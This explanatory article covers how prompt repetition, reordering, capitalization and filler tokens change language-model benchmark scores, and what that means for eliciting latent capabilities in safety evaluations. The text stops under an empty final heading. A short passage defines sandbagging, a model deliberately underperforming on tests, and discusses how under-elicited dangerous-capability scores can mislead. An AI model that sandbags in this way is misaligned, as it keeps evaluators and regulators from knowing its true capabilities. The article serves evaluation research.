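# Repeating, reordering and emphasizing prompts to find hidden capabilities in language models

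## Why the form of a prompt matters when testing a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. To find out what such a model can do, researchers give it many prompts with known answers and count how often it gets them right. That count depends on the questions, but also on how the tester typed them. Take one short question in five forms:

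- Plain: The train leaves at 14:50. The journey takes 85 minutes. When does the train arrive?
- Repeated: The train leaves at 14:50. The journey takes 85 minutes. When does the train arrive?
- Reordered: When does the train arrive? The train leaves at 14:50. The journey takes 85 minutes.
- Partly capitalized: The train leaves at 14:50. The journey takes 85 MINUTES. When does the train ARRIVE?
- Prefixed with urgency: This is urgent and the answer must be right. The train leaves at 14:50. The journey takes 85 minutes. When does the train arrive?

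All five prompts have the same departure time, duration and task, and the right answer is always 16:15. Changes like these are salience manipulations, which make some of a prompt's content more prominent without adding information about the task. Most people would give the same answer to all five, but language models often do not. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, report that typing the prompt twice raised one model's accuracy from 21% to 97% on a list-searching task, though they had designed that task to show the effect.

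### How a model processes a prompt

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model works on these numbers, not on letters. "Minutes" and "MINUTES" become different numbers, and the all-caps word may be split into more tokens.

Each token occupies one position in a sequence. The model represents each position as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a fixed series of steps called layers. At each layer, a position can take in information from other positions through attention. The model computes a weight for every position it may draw on, which determines how much information comes from that position. The weights add up to one, so giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others. A real model computes many such sets of weights in parallel.

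Most language models use causal attention, a restriction that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the plain form of the train question, the model processes "14:50" before anything in the sequence indicates what the question will be. The words of the question come last, so they can draw on both the time and the duration. In the reordered form, the question comes first, so the time and the duration can draw on it, but it can't draw on them. Leviathan and colleagues give this as the reason order can matter at all. Their clearest example is a multiple-choice prompt that lists the options first, so the model processes each option before it has seen the question.

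The model produces its answer one token at a time, and later tokens can draw on earlier ones. A tester can therefore let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers ("85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes"), which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. A model that must answer at once has to do all its work within its fixed number of layers. Many experiments on the form of prompts forbid written reasoning, so anyone reading a score needs to know whether the tester allowed it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

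### What a low score can establish

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. A capability evaluation systematically tests both. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

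"Trying" is in scare quotes because it is far from clear what trying amounts to in a language model. But the conditional form of the definition is useful because it makes success stronger evidence than failure. A model that reliably solves a kind of problem can solve it, whereas a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test did not meet the condition. If a model reliably gets timetable questions wrong in the plain form and right in the repeated form, then on this account it had the ability all along. The ability was a latent capability, meaning one that is present in the trained model but that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

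Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, does this. Its methods include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a Python interpreter, and generating several answers and keeping the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing latent abilities, and a Python interpreter can enhance them by giving the model something it did not have. If writing a prompt in capital letters genuinely raises a score, the model most likely already had the ability, because capitals add nothing comparable.

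Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that makes it look less capable than it is. It differs from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, but both produce misleadingly low scores.

Underestimating a model's capabilities is a nuisance for most purposes, but it matters more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes such tests as covering knowledge relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. A low score on these tests lets a developer go ahead, so a tester who stops early gets the convenient result.

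Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, since the model can do at least that much. No result establishes an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test drew out the model's best performance. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then ran the same model with a new scaffold, meaning software that structures the model's work and supplies tools. With the scaffold, the model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts, so a regulator who had read only the first figure would have underestimated it.

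Newer systems show gaps of similar size. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of puzzle games under the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and the old record was summarized. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard software and 98.6% under software suited to the model, both at the highest reasoning effort. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

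These are puzzle games, not weapons tests, and changing the model's memory of its own work is a much bigger intervention than capitalising a few words. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also has a good reason to use its standard software, which tests every company's model under the same conditions. But a fair comparison between models doesn't measure the most a model can do, which is what safety decisions need to know. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them.

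Safety decisions still rely on such claims. A developer may present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and the simplest one is that the model is too weak to do the harm in question. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this argument assumes a model probably couldn't do damage with an ability that never appeared in testing. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts arguments of this type when the developer can show a large margin. GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even in that case the paper finds it hard to rule out that later additions such as scaffolding could make a system dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), includes adequate elicitation among the assumptions that developers should have to state and defend, and calls for regulation to halt development when developers cannot justify them.

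When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators have to elicit a model's abilities better than an attacker could. For a system that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no such ceiling, since it might use abilities that no evaluator found. Small changes to a prompt matter mainly for misuse. Attackers differ widely in skill and computing power, as the AI Security Institute points out, and few could build a good scaffold, but anyone can paste a question twice. If a dangerous ability appeared under such an easy change, even the least competent attacker could reach it, and an evaluator would have little excuse for missing it. Experiments have to settle whether such changes do uncover dangerous abilities, and most of the experiments concern arithmetic and school examinations.

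### Salience, access and computation

A changed prompt can raise a score for quite different reasons. The model may give more weight to content that it could already use. Its tokens may be able to draw on content that was previously out of reach. Or there may be more token positions in which to compute before the answer is due. These are salience, access and computation, and only the first is salience in the strict sense. (The umbrella term "salience manipulation" describes what the tester does to the prompt. It does not settle what happens inside the model.)

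Capitalizing words comes closest to changing only their salience, though it also changes the tokens and may add a few. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) changed only the case of letters, so both versions of a prompt had to match character for character once lowercased. The capitalized words drew more attention weight, but accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell. A claim that a prompt improves accuracy therefore needs its own evidence, even where salience has changed.

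With causal attention, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In a prompt of *n* tokens, the token at position *i* can therefore draw on *i* tokens, and only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. If the prompt is repeated, the token at position *i* of the second copy can draw on *n* + *i* tokens, including all *n* tokens of the first copy. *PARTREP* (2026), a paper on repeating selected parts of a prompt, calls the later copy an "echo" that can attend back over the full context.

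*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) calculates how this access grows with *k* copies of a prompt. Each copy attends to itself and to every earlier copy, which gives *k*(*k* + 1)/2 blocks of attention. In the *k* blocks where a copy attends to itself, tokens still can't draw on later tokens. In the rest, every token of the later copy can draw on every token of the earlier one. Two copies give one unrestricted block out of three, and five copies give ten out of fifteen. Reordering a prompt only redistributes access. When the question goes first, the time and the duration can draw on it, but it can no longer draw on them.

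Computation is the least intuitive of the three. The model runs a separate calculation for each token position at every layer, and later positions can use the results. Extra tokens between a question and its answer could therefore help even if they carry no content. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that filler placed before the problem should not help, because its tokens cannot draw on a problem that comes later. The gain is also limited because filler adds parallel calculations but no layers, whereas the model feeds each token of written reasoning back in as input and processes it through all the layers again.

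For some years, there was little evidence that filler text helped commercial models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, but warned against assuming that larger models would behave the same way. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) later found that filler counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer immediately.

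The five forms of the train question differ in how they could affect the model's answer. Capitals mainly affect salience. The urgent opening adds tokens, but they come before the question, so the model cannot use them to work on it, and they give it no access to new facts. Reordering changes access without changing the number of tokens. Repetition could work through salience, computation and access at once, so a gain from repetition does not by itself show which of them caused it. Leviathan and colleagues tried to separate two of these causes by padding prompts with periods to the length of the repeated version. The padding did not help, which is evidence against computation as the cause in the models they tested in early 2025. Computation could still be the cause in models like Opus 4.5, which gain from filler.

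How an evaluator should test a model depends on why changing the prompt improves its answers. Some changes help by giving the model better access to the question or more computation before it answers. Written reasoning can do both, since a model that begins by restating the problem adds a second copy to the sequence, and every step it writes adds positions. A test that allows written reasoning may therefore already have captured those gains. There is less reason to expect this when a change helps by making part of the question more salient, because a model that gives too little weight to one condition may go on doing so while it reasons.

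The fourth possibility is that the score changed without any change in ability, for instance because the new wording led the model to format its answers in a way that the scoring program accepts more often. This is a prompt artifact. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, reports that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak at distinguishing "actual capabilities" from "test-taking artifacts".

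## Repeating the whole prompt

Repetition helps most when a prompt contains a long list and the question comes only at the end. Leviathan and colleagues built such a task, NameIndex, in which 50 names precede the question "What's the 25th name?" While the model processes the list, nothing indicates that position will matter, since the question could just as well be which name comes first in the alphabet. The model can use the earlier names as it processes each new one, so it could keep a running count, but a count is only one of many things it might compute about a list. When it reaches the question, it must connect "25th" to the right name using only the question's few tokens and a fixed number of layers.

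In a repeated prompt, the second copy of each name comes after the full list and question. When the model processes the second copy of the 25th name, it can use the word "25th" as well as the 24 names before it, so it can work out at that position that this is the name to report. At the last token of the repeated question, the model then only has to find that name and copy it. Leviathan and colleagues did not look inside the models, so their experiment can't confirm that the models solve the task in exactly this way.

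Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. With a single copy, the model already did better than a random pick from the list, which would be right 2% of the time. The ability to pick out the 25th name was latent, though it is not an impressive one.

### Seventy tests, 47 wins

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models in February and March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced them. Five of the seven benchmarks were standard: ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science questions), MMLU-Pro (harder questions from many subjects), and GSM8K and MATH (mathematics). The other two were NameIndex and MiddleMatch, where the prompt lists 40 names with many repeats and the model has to find the one between two others. The researchers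 ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question before the options and once with it after, which makes ten tests per model and 70 in total. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

For each test, they compared the single and repeated prompts using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt and wrongly with the other. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if *p* was below 0.1. Repetition won 47 tests and lost none.

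A threshold of 0.1 is lenient. If repetition had no effect, about 7 of the 70 tests would still come out significant, with three or four wins and about as many losses. The actual result, 47 wins and no losses, is far from that. The tests are not independent, since the same questions recur across models and layouts, so luck could produce a lopsided result more easily, though surely not one this lopsided.

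It is less clear how much favourable tests raised the number of wins. Fourteen of the 70 tests used the two custom tasks, and another 21 put the options before the question, where repetition should help. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, it must also have won 12 of the 35 tests with conventional layouts, where chance would give about two. So the effect also occurs in ordinary prompts, though it is smaller there, as Leviathan and colleagues report for multiple-choice questions with the question first.

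They also tried adding "Let me repeat that:" between the copies, which made little difference on most tasks. Three copies usually did about as well as two, but often did much better on NameIndex and MiddleMatch. Access to the entire prompt does not quite explain this gain by itself, because the model already has that access when it processes each name in the second copy. In the third copy, it can also use versions of the other names that it computed with the question available, and it has more positions in which to compute. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* likewise reports that further copies kept improving results at labeling the individual words of a text.

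Their unsuccessful padding with periods is a sham control, a comparison prompt that matches a manipulation in length or look but omits the feature researchers think matters. It rules out length alone as the cause, but periods may be poorly suited to extra computation, especially when the model is told to ignore them. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appended blocks of empty text to questions about images and tested whether six models could answer from the block alone. A block of dots held almost no usable information in four models, while a block of spaces held a good deal in five.

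### Testing the access explanation

The best evidence that access matters comes from experiments that directly cut or restore it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading tests. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first, but 54.5% when the question and answer options came first, because the model then processed the options without access to the passage.

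They then blocked the options from drawing on the passage in the better layout, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. Next, they kept the worse layout but replaced the model's internal representations of the options with those from the better one, which raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5%. Finally, they repeated the options after the passage, which needs no access to the model's internals. Accuracy rose to 62.8%, closing more than half of the gap.

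The blocking result probably overstates how much it matters that the options can draw on the passage. Blocking lowered the score by 12 points more than the worse layout did, even though the options can't draw on the passage in that layout either, so some of the loss may come from blocking disrupting the model in other ways. Blocking can also understate how much a model depends on a link. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of questions about images, blocking the answer position from drawing directly on the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because tokens in between had already picked up the question's content. The two repairs are more convincing evidence because disrupting the model would not raise its score.

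Ok and Lee also considered whether the awkward layout was merely unfamiliar. Five worked examples in that layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Models without causal attention, such as BERT, had a gap of only 0.02 points between the layouts.

### Why repeating the question alone did not help

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no benefit from repetition. They gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading datasets, SQuAD, HotPotQA and Natural Questions, stating each question one, three or five times in the prompt. The largest gain in any setting was six points, but a statistical test across all models, datasets and settings found no significant difference (*p* = 0.70). Two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, were also in Leviathan and colleagues' experiment, where repetition improved every model. The choice of models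 therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, not the whole prompt. In their main setting, the passage came first and the question followed it up to five times in a row, so the model always processed the passage without access to the question. Repetition only gave the early words of a short question access to its later words, which probably helps little. So far, their results are what the access explanation predicts.

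Another of their settings fits this explanation less well. The question appeared both before and after the passage, so the model could use it while processing the whole passage. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% on HotPotQA in this layout and 58% with the question only at the end, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 63% both ways. Perhaps these tasks don't require access to the question while processing the passage. To answer a question about a passage, the model mostly has to find, at the last tokens, a phrase that matches the question, and attention is well suited to that. But finding the 25th name in a list requires counting through the names, which the model can do better if the question is available while it processes them.

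Shaier and colleagues also asked the questions without any passage. The question was then almost the entire prompt, so repeating it was close to repeating the whole prompt. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed within a point of their single-question scores, presumably because answering depended on having learned the fact in training. Llama 3.1, a smaller model, rose from 24% to 30% on HotPotQA and by two or three points on the other datasets. A gain confined to one or two small models might not show up in a pooled test, but one as widespread as Leviathan and colleagues report probably would.

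The type of answer seems to matter less. Shaier and colleagues asked for free answers and accepted any output that contained the right phrase, while most of Leviathan and colleagues' tests on standard benchmarks were multiple-choice. But NameIndex and MiddleMatch also require free answers, and every model gained strongly on them. In these tasks, as in options-first questions, the model processes material before it reaches the question and can't easily make up for that with a lookup afterwards.

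Zhang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing which parts of a prompt to repeat, though their prompts include images. Across nine open models and 12 benchmarks, repeating only the question added 0.3 points on average, while repeating the image and the question together added 0.8.

### Repeating selected parts

If only some parts of a prompt benefit from repetition, repeating everything is wasteful. The method in *PARTREP* appends only about 15% of the prompt's tokens, choosing those that are hardest to predict from the text before them because their information is least likely to appear elsewhere in the prompt. A small trained network selects these tokens, and the phrase "Pay attention to these key tokens" introduces them. On the small model Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 66.9% with a single prompt, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with the selected tokens.

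Repeating randomly chosen tokens helped much less, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from the extra length or the request to pay attention. The random tokens are a better control than a row of periods because they come from the prompt and follow the same introductory phrase.

*PARTREP* also found that full repetition sometimes lowered scores. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 62.5% to 60.3% and Gemma 4 from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2 rose slightly, from 54.1% to 54.8%. These were single runs on small models, so a difference of a point or less means little. Qwen's 2.2-point drop is harder to dismiss because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Leviathan and colleagues reported no losses, but that result evidently does not hold for every model.

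An evaluator might instead repeat only the instructions. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, gave seven models 300 medical multiple-choice questions and an instruction to work through eight headings, from the facts of the case to a final answer. A second copy of the instruction raised the share of responses that passed all eight automatic checks from 90.2% to 93.2%. Overall accuracy was 60.21% with either one copy or two, although of the 2,100 combinations of model and question, 170 did better with two copies and 171 did better with one.

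Repeating an instruction can therefore change how a model formats its answers without changing how many it gets right. Repeating a whole prompt also repeats any instructions about answer format, so it could produce a prompt artifact. Leviathan and colleagues report that repetition did not change the format of the outputs, so a format change is unlikely to explain their gains.

### When the model restates the question itself

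Most of the benefit for text disappears when a model can reason before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition did significantly better in 5 of 28 tests, significantly worse in 1, and made no significant difference in 22. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 28 tests, so this is weak evidence of any remaining effect. Zhang and colleagues found the same decline in Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised its average score on five text benchmarks by 3.1 points when it had to answer directly, but by only 0.7 when the prompt allowed reasoning.

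Older models gained from repetition both when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed the question with the words "Read the question again:" and a second copy of it. They already attributed the gain to the second copy's ability to draw on the whole of the first, and they found attention of this kind in Llama 2. On arithmetic tests, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gained an average of 3.8 points when it answered directly and 2.2 with written reasoning. Llama 2 70B rose from 49.7% to 56.7% on GSM8K with written reasoning.

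The results for ChatGPT were more mixed. Re-reading helped in 71% of the experiments, but when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, it lowered the score on the algebra set AQuA from 63.8% to 59.5%. Xu and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had been trained on such datasets with worked solutions, since it wrote out its reasoning on them unasked, and that additional instructions disrupted this behavior. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then declined. One reason the researchers suggest is that the models started to repeat the question themselves.

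When models reasoned in writing, re-reading the question helped in 2023 but much less in 2025. A likely reason is that newer models do the re-reading themselves. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how three open reasoning models began their responses to GSM8K questions. A classifier trained to recognise a restatement of the question in the first 32 words found one in 71% to 86% of the responses. For one of the models, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, answers were right 63.8% of the time with a restatement and 57.2% without. This is weak evidence that restating helps, because the questions a model restates may be easier.

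Hao and colleagues therefore took reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, cut it off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The added words raised the share of correct answers from 15.9% to 26.2% for the DeepSeek-trained model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. A base version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training stayed at 10.6%.

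The two branches differed only in the added words, so those words caused the improvement. But they may have worked by leading the model to check a faulty argument. A phrase such as "let me check this again", which doesn't mention the question, would have been a useful control.

Models can also restate too much of the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of seven models' reasoning that consisted of three-token sequences copied from the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for Claude to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. The paper treats copying on this scale as a fault and uses further training to reduce it.

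### Newer models and images

Zhang and colleagues ran the most careful test on models from 2026, using questions about images. Their prompts repeated both the image and the question. Over 12 benchmarks, average scores rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for all three models. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 5.6 points, for Gemini 3 Flash on the visual mathematics set MATH-Vision.

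Repeating the prompt also helped when models could reason in writing before answering. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that handles images, gained 1.3 points when it had to answer directly and 1.4 when it could reason first. The more recent Qwen3.8-27B gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points at every level of reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can rewrite the question as it reasons but can't write out the image, and the image tokens it processed before the question stay the same. If they are right, reasoning doesn't replace repetition when a test includes pictures or diagrams.

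However, repetition lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on a task that required models to locate an object in a picture, perhaps because two copies of an image make positions ambiguous.

There is less evidence that repeating text prompts helps current models. *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, a blog post by the software vendor Orq.ai, reports that the gains hold across 13 newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro. But a company blog is weak support for a general claim, and Zhang and colleagues' text-only result comes from an older model, so it is unclear whether repeating a text prompt still helps the strongest models of late 2026.

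### Tokens, time and memory

Repeating a prompt doubles the number of input tokens, which costs more if the provider charges by the token. It adds little delay, because a model can process input tokens in parallel and the answer, which it has to generate one token at a time, does not get longer. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time except with Anthropic's models on very long requests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, repeating the image and question changed each model family's average response time by at most 0.16 seconds, on answers that took between two and five seconds. By contrast, the restatements that Hao and colleagues measured in the DeepSeek-trained model averaged 219 output tokens.

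Memory and computation grow faster. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, so two copies take twice the memory. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the computation it needs quadruples. Attention is only a small part of the computation on short prompts, and *PARTREP* found that the total computation for processing the prompt roughly doubled, from 1.55 to 3.14 trillion operations. Repeating only the selected tokens took 59.4% of the memory and 79.0% of the computation of full repetition.

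As prompts get longer, the extra computation for attention matters more and the benefit of repetition may disappear. On the long-text benchmark RULER, full repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 points at 8,000, but had no effect at 16,000. Repetition is therefore more practical for an exam question than for the record of an agent's work over several hours, which takes far more computation to repeat and may exceed the model's input limit when doubled.

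## Repeats and filler text when the model must answer at once

Suppose a model must answer the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" at once, and the prompt has ten dots between the question and the word "Answer:". The dots add to the few positions the model would otherwise have for retrieving 74 and 6 and adding them. It can retrieve tungsten's number at one position and carbon's at another, then combine them just before it answers.

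Filler text has to come after the question, because the model can't use the question while processing text that comes before it. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on Claude Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" repeated as filler. On products of two four-digit numbers, accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with filler after the question and 73.4% with filler before it. On nested arithmetic, it was 45.8%, 52.5% and 44.2%, respectively. On both tasks, the difference between no filler and filler before the question is within the margin of error.

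### Teaching a small model to use dots

The first clear success with filler came from models trained to use it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman gave small four-layer models a puzzle called 3SUM. Each puzzle is a list of items of a few digits each, and the model has to decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum (so 2 + 3 + 5 counts as zero).

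With dots between the puzzle and the answer, the model can process all the pairs of items in parallel. It can add one pair at each dot and, one layer later, check at that dot whether some third item brings the sum to zero. At the answer position, the model then only has to determine whether any check succeeded. Filler is much less suited to problems with many dependent steps, because it adds no layers.

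On lists of 12 items, the models scored 100% with dots and 66%, which is close to guessing, without them. They learned to use the dots only when half of their training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. Training on dots alone gave the same accuracy as using no dots. In eight of nine runs, training on worked solutions in which each step depended on the previous one did not help either. Most reasoning that people write down has this dependence between steps, so there was little reason to expect a commercial model to learn the skill from ordinary text. Some of the largest gains from filler have since appeared in arithmetic, although the paper predicted that adding whole numbers would be too simple for filler to help large models.

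### Greenblatt's experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported those gains in December 2025 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. One of the two datasets has 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. A typical problem is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2,034.

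The other dataset has 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from the American middle-school contest MATHCOUNTS and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt assembled it because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized answers from better-known collections. It solved 80% to 90% of their problems without reasoning, and it did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. On the new set, it scored lower on harder problems. Greenblatt printed ten random problems that should take a strong high-school student three to four minutes, and Opus 4.5 solved six of them when the prompt contained five copies of the problem. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

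Greenblatt asked the model to answer immediately with only a number. Earlier turns of the conversation showed ten solved problems from the same dataset. In the repeat condition, the problem was followed by more copies of itself, with labels such as "Problem (repeat 2)". In the filler condition, it was followed by the numbers from 1 to some limit, with an explanation that they were there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". For Claude models, Greenblatt also started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it could not begin with reasoning.

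The table shows accuracy in percent as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Opus 4.5, arithmetic | Opus 4, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.5, arithmetic | GPT-4.1, arithmetic | Haiku 3.5, arithmetic | Opus 4.5, competition | Sonnet 4.5, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 42.9 | 34.7 | 15.3 | 9.5 | 45.2 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 49.9 | 41.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 49.2 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 42.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 51.3 | 39.1 |
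| 5 | 59.9 | 53.8 | 42.1 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 51.2 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 54.7 | 42.8 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 20 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 42.3 | 14.8 | 9.3 | – | – |
| 40 | 59.9 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 14.2 | 9.4 | – | – |

The second copy accounts for well over half of Opus 4.5's gain on arithmetic, and copies after the fifth add little. Accuracy with filler follows a similar curve but declines sooner. Opus 4.5 scored 56.5% on arithmetic when the filler counted to 30, 58.7% when it counted to 100 and 55.5% when it counted to 1,000. GPT-4.1 gained nothing on arithmetic from filler of any length, and its score fell from 15.8% to 11.0% when the filler counted to 1,000.

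Luck can't explain the main results. Five copies of the problem raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by six points, with a *p*-value below one in a million in a paired test. But a reader objected that the explanation in the filler prompt, rather than the numbers used as filler, might have helped by encouraging the model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this with further runs on the competition problems. Without the explanation, Opus 4.5 scored 50.4%. When the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%, the same as with the original wording. When the prompt promised filler but none followed, it scored 45.8%, hardly more than the 45.2% it scored without any mention of filler. This last prompt is a good sham control because it keeps the encouraging words and removes only the extra token positions.

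The content of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's score, which was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of the dummy Latin text "lorem ipsum".

### Which models gain

Greenblatt then tried the best settings from these runs on a wider range of models. Some of the results, again in percent:

| Model | Arithmetic, 1 copy | 10 copies | Filler to 100 | Competition, 1 copy | 5 copies | Filler to 300 |
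|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
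| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

Repeats helped more reliably than filler. They clearly helped GPT-5.2 on both datasets, while filler had no measurable effect on its arithmetic and helped little on the competition problems. On the competition problems, Qwen3-235B gained four points from repeats and about one from filler, which could be chance. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Haiku 4.5 gained from neither.

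Gemini 3 Pro's collapse with filler on arithmetic looks like a prompt artifact. Filler raised its score on the competition problems by about seven points, so it can evidently use the extra positions. The scoring is a more likely cause of the drop. Users can't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, and a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), counted any Gemini response that included reasoning as wrong. Some amounts of filler and some numbers of repeats made such responses much more common. If the same rule applied in December, the drop to 31.8% may mostly reflect how often the model reasoned when it wasn't allowed to.

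Baherwani and colleagues ran into the opposite error. Counting from 1 to 100 seemed to raise Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score from 61.7% to 91.7%. But the model had reasoned in writing in roughly 90% of its outputs, despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those. It probably reasoned on the harder problems, so the remaining outputs came from easier ones. Discarding such outputs also inflated Opus 4.5's score, which was 67.4% with this method but between 57.0% and 58.3% when the researchers prevented the reasoning by writing "Answer:" for the model. Anthropic's interface doesn't allow this with Opus 4.6.

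Filler can also disrupt the format of a model's answers. When Baherwani and colleagues used animal names as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its score by 1.5 points.

### A threshold for using repeats

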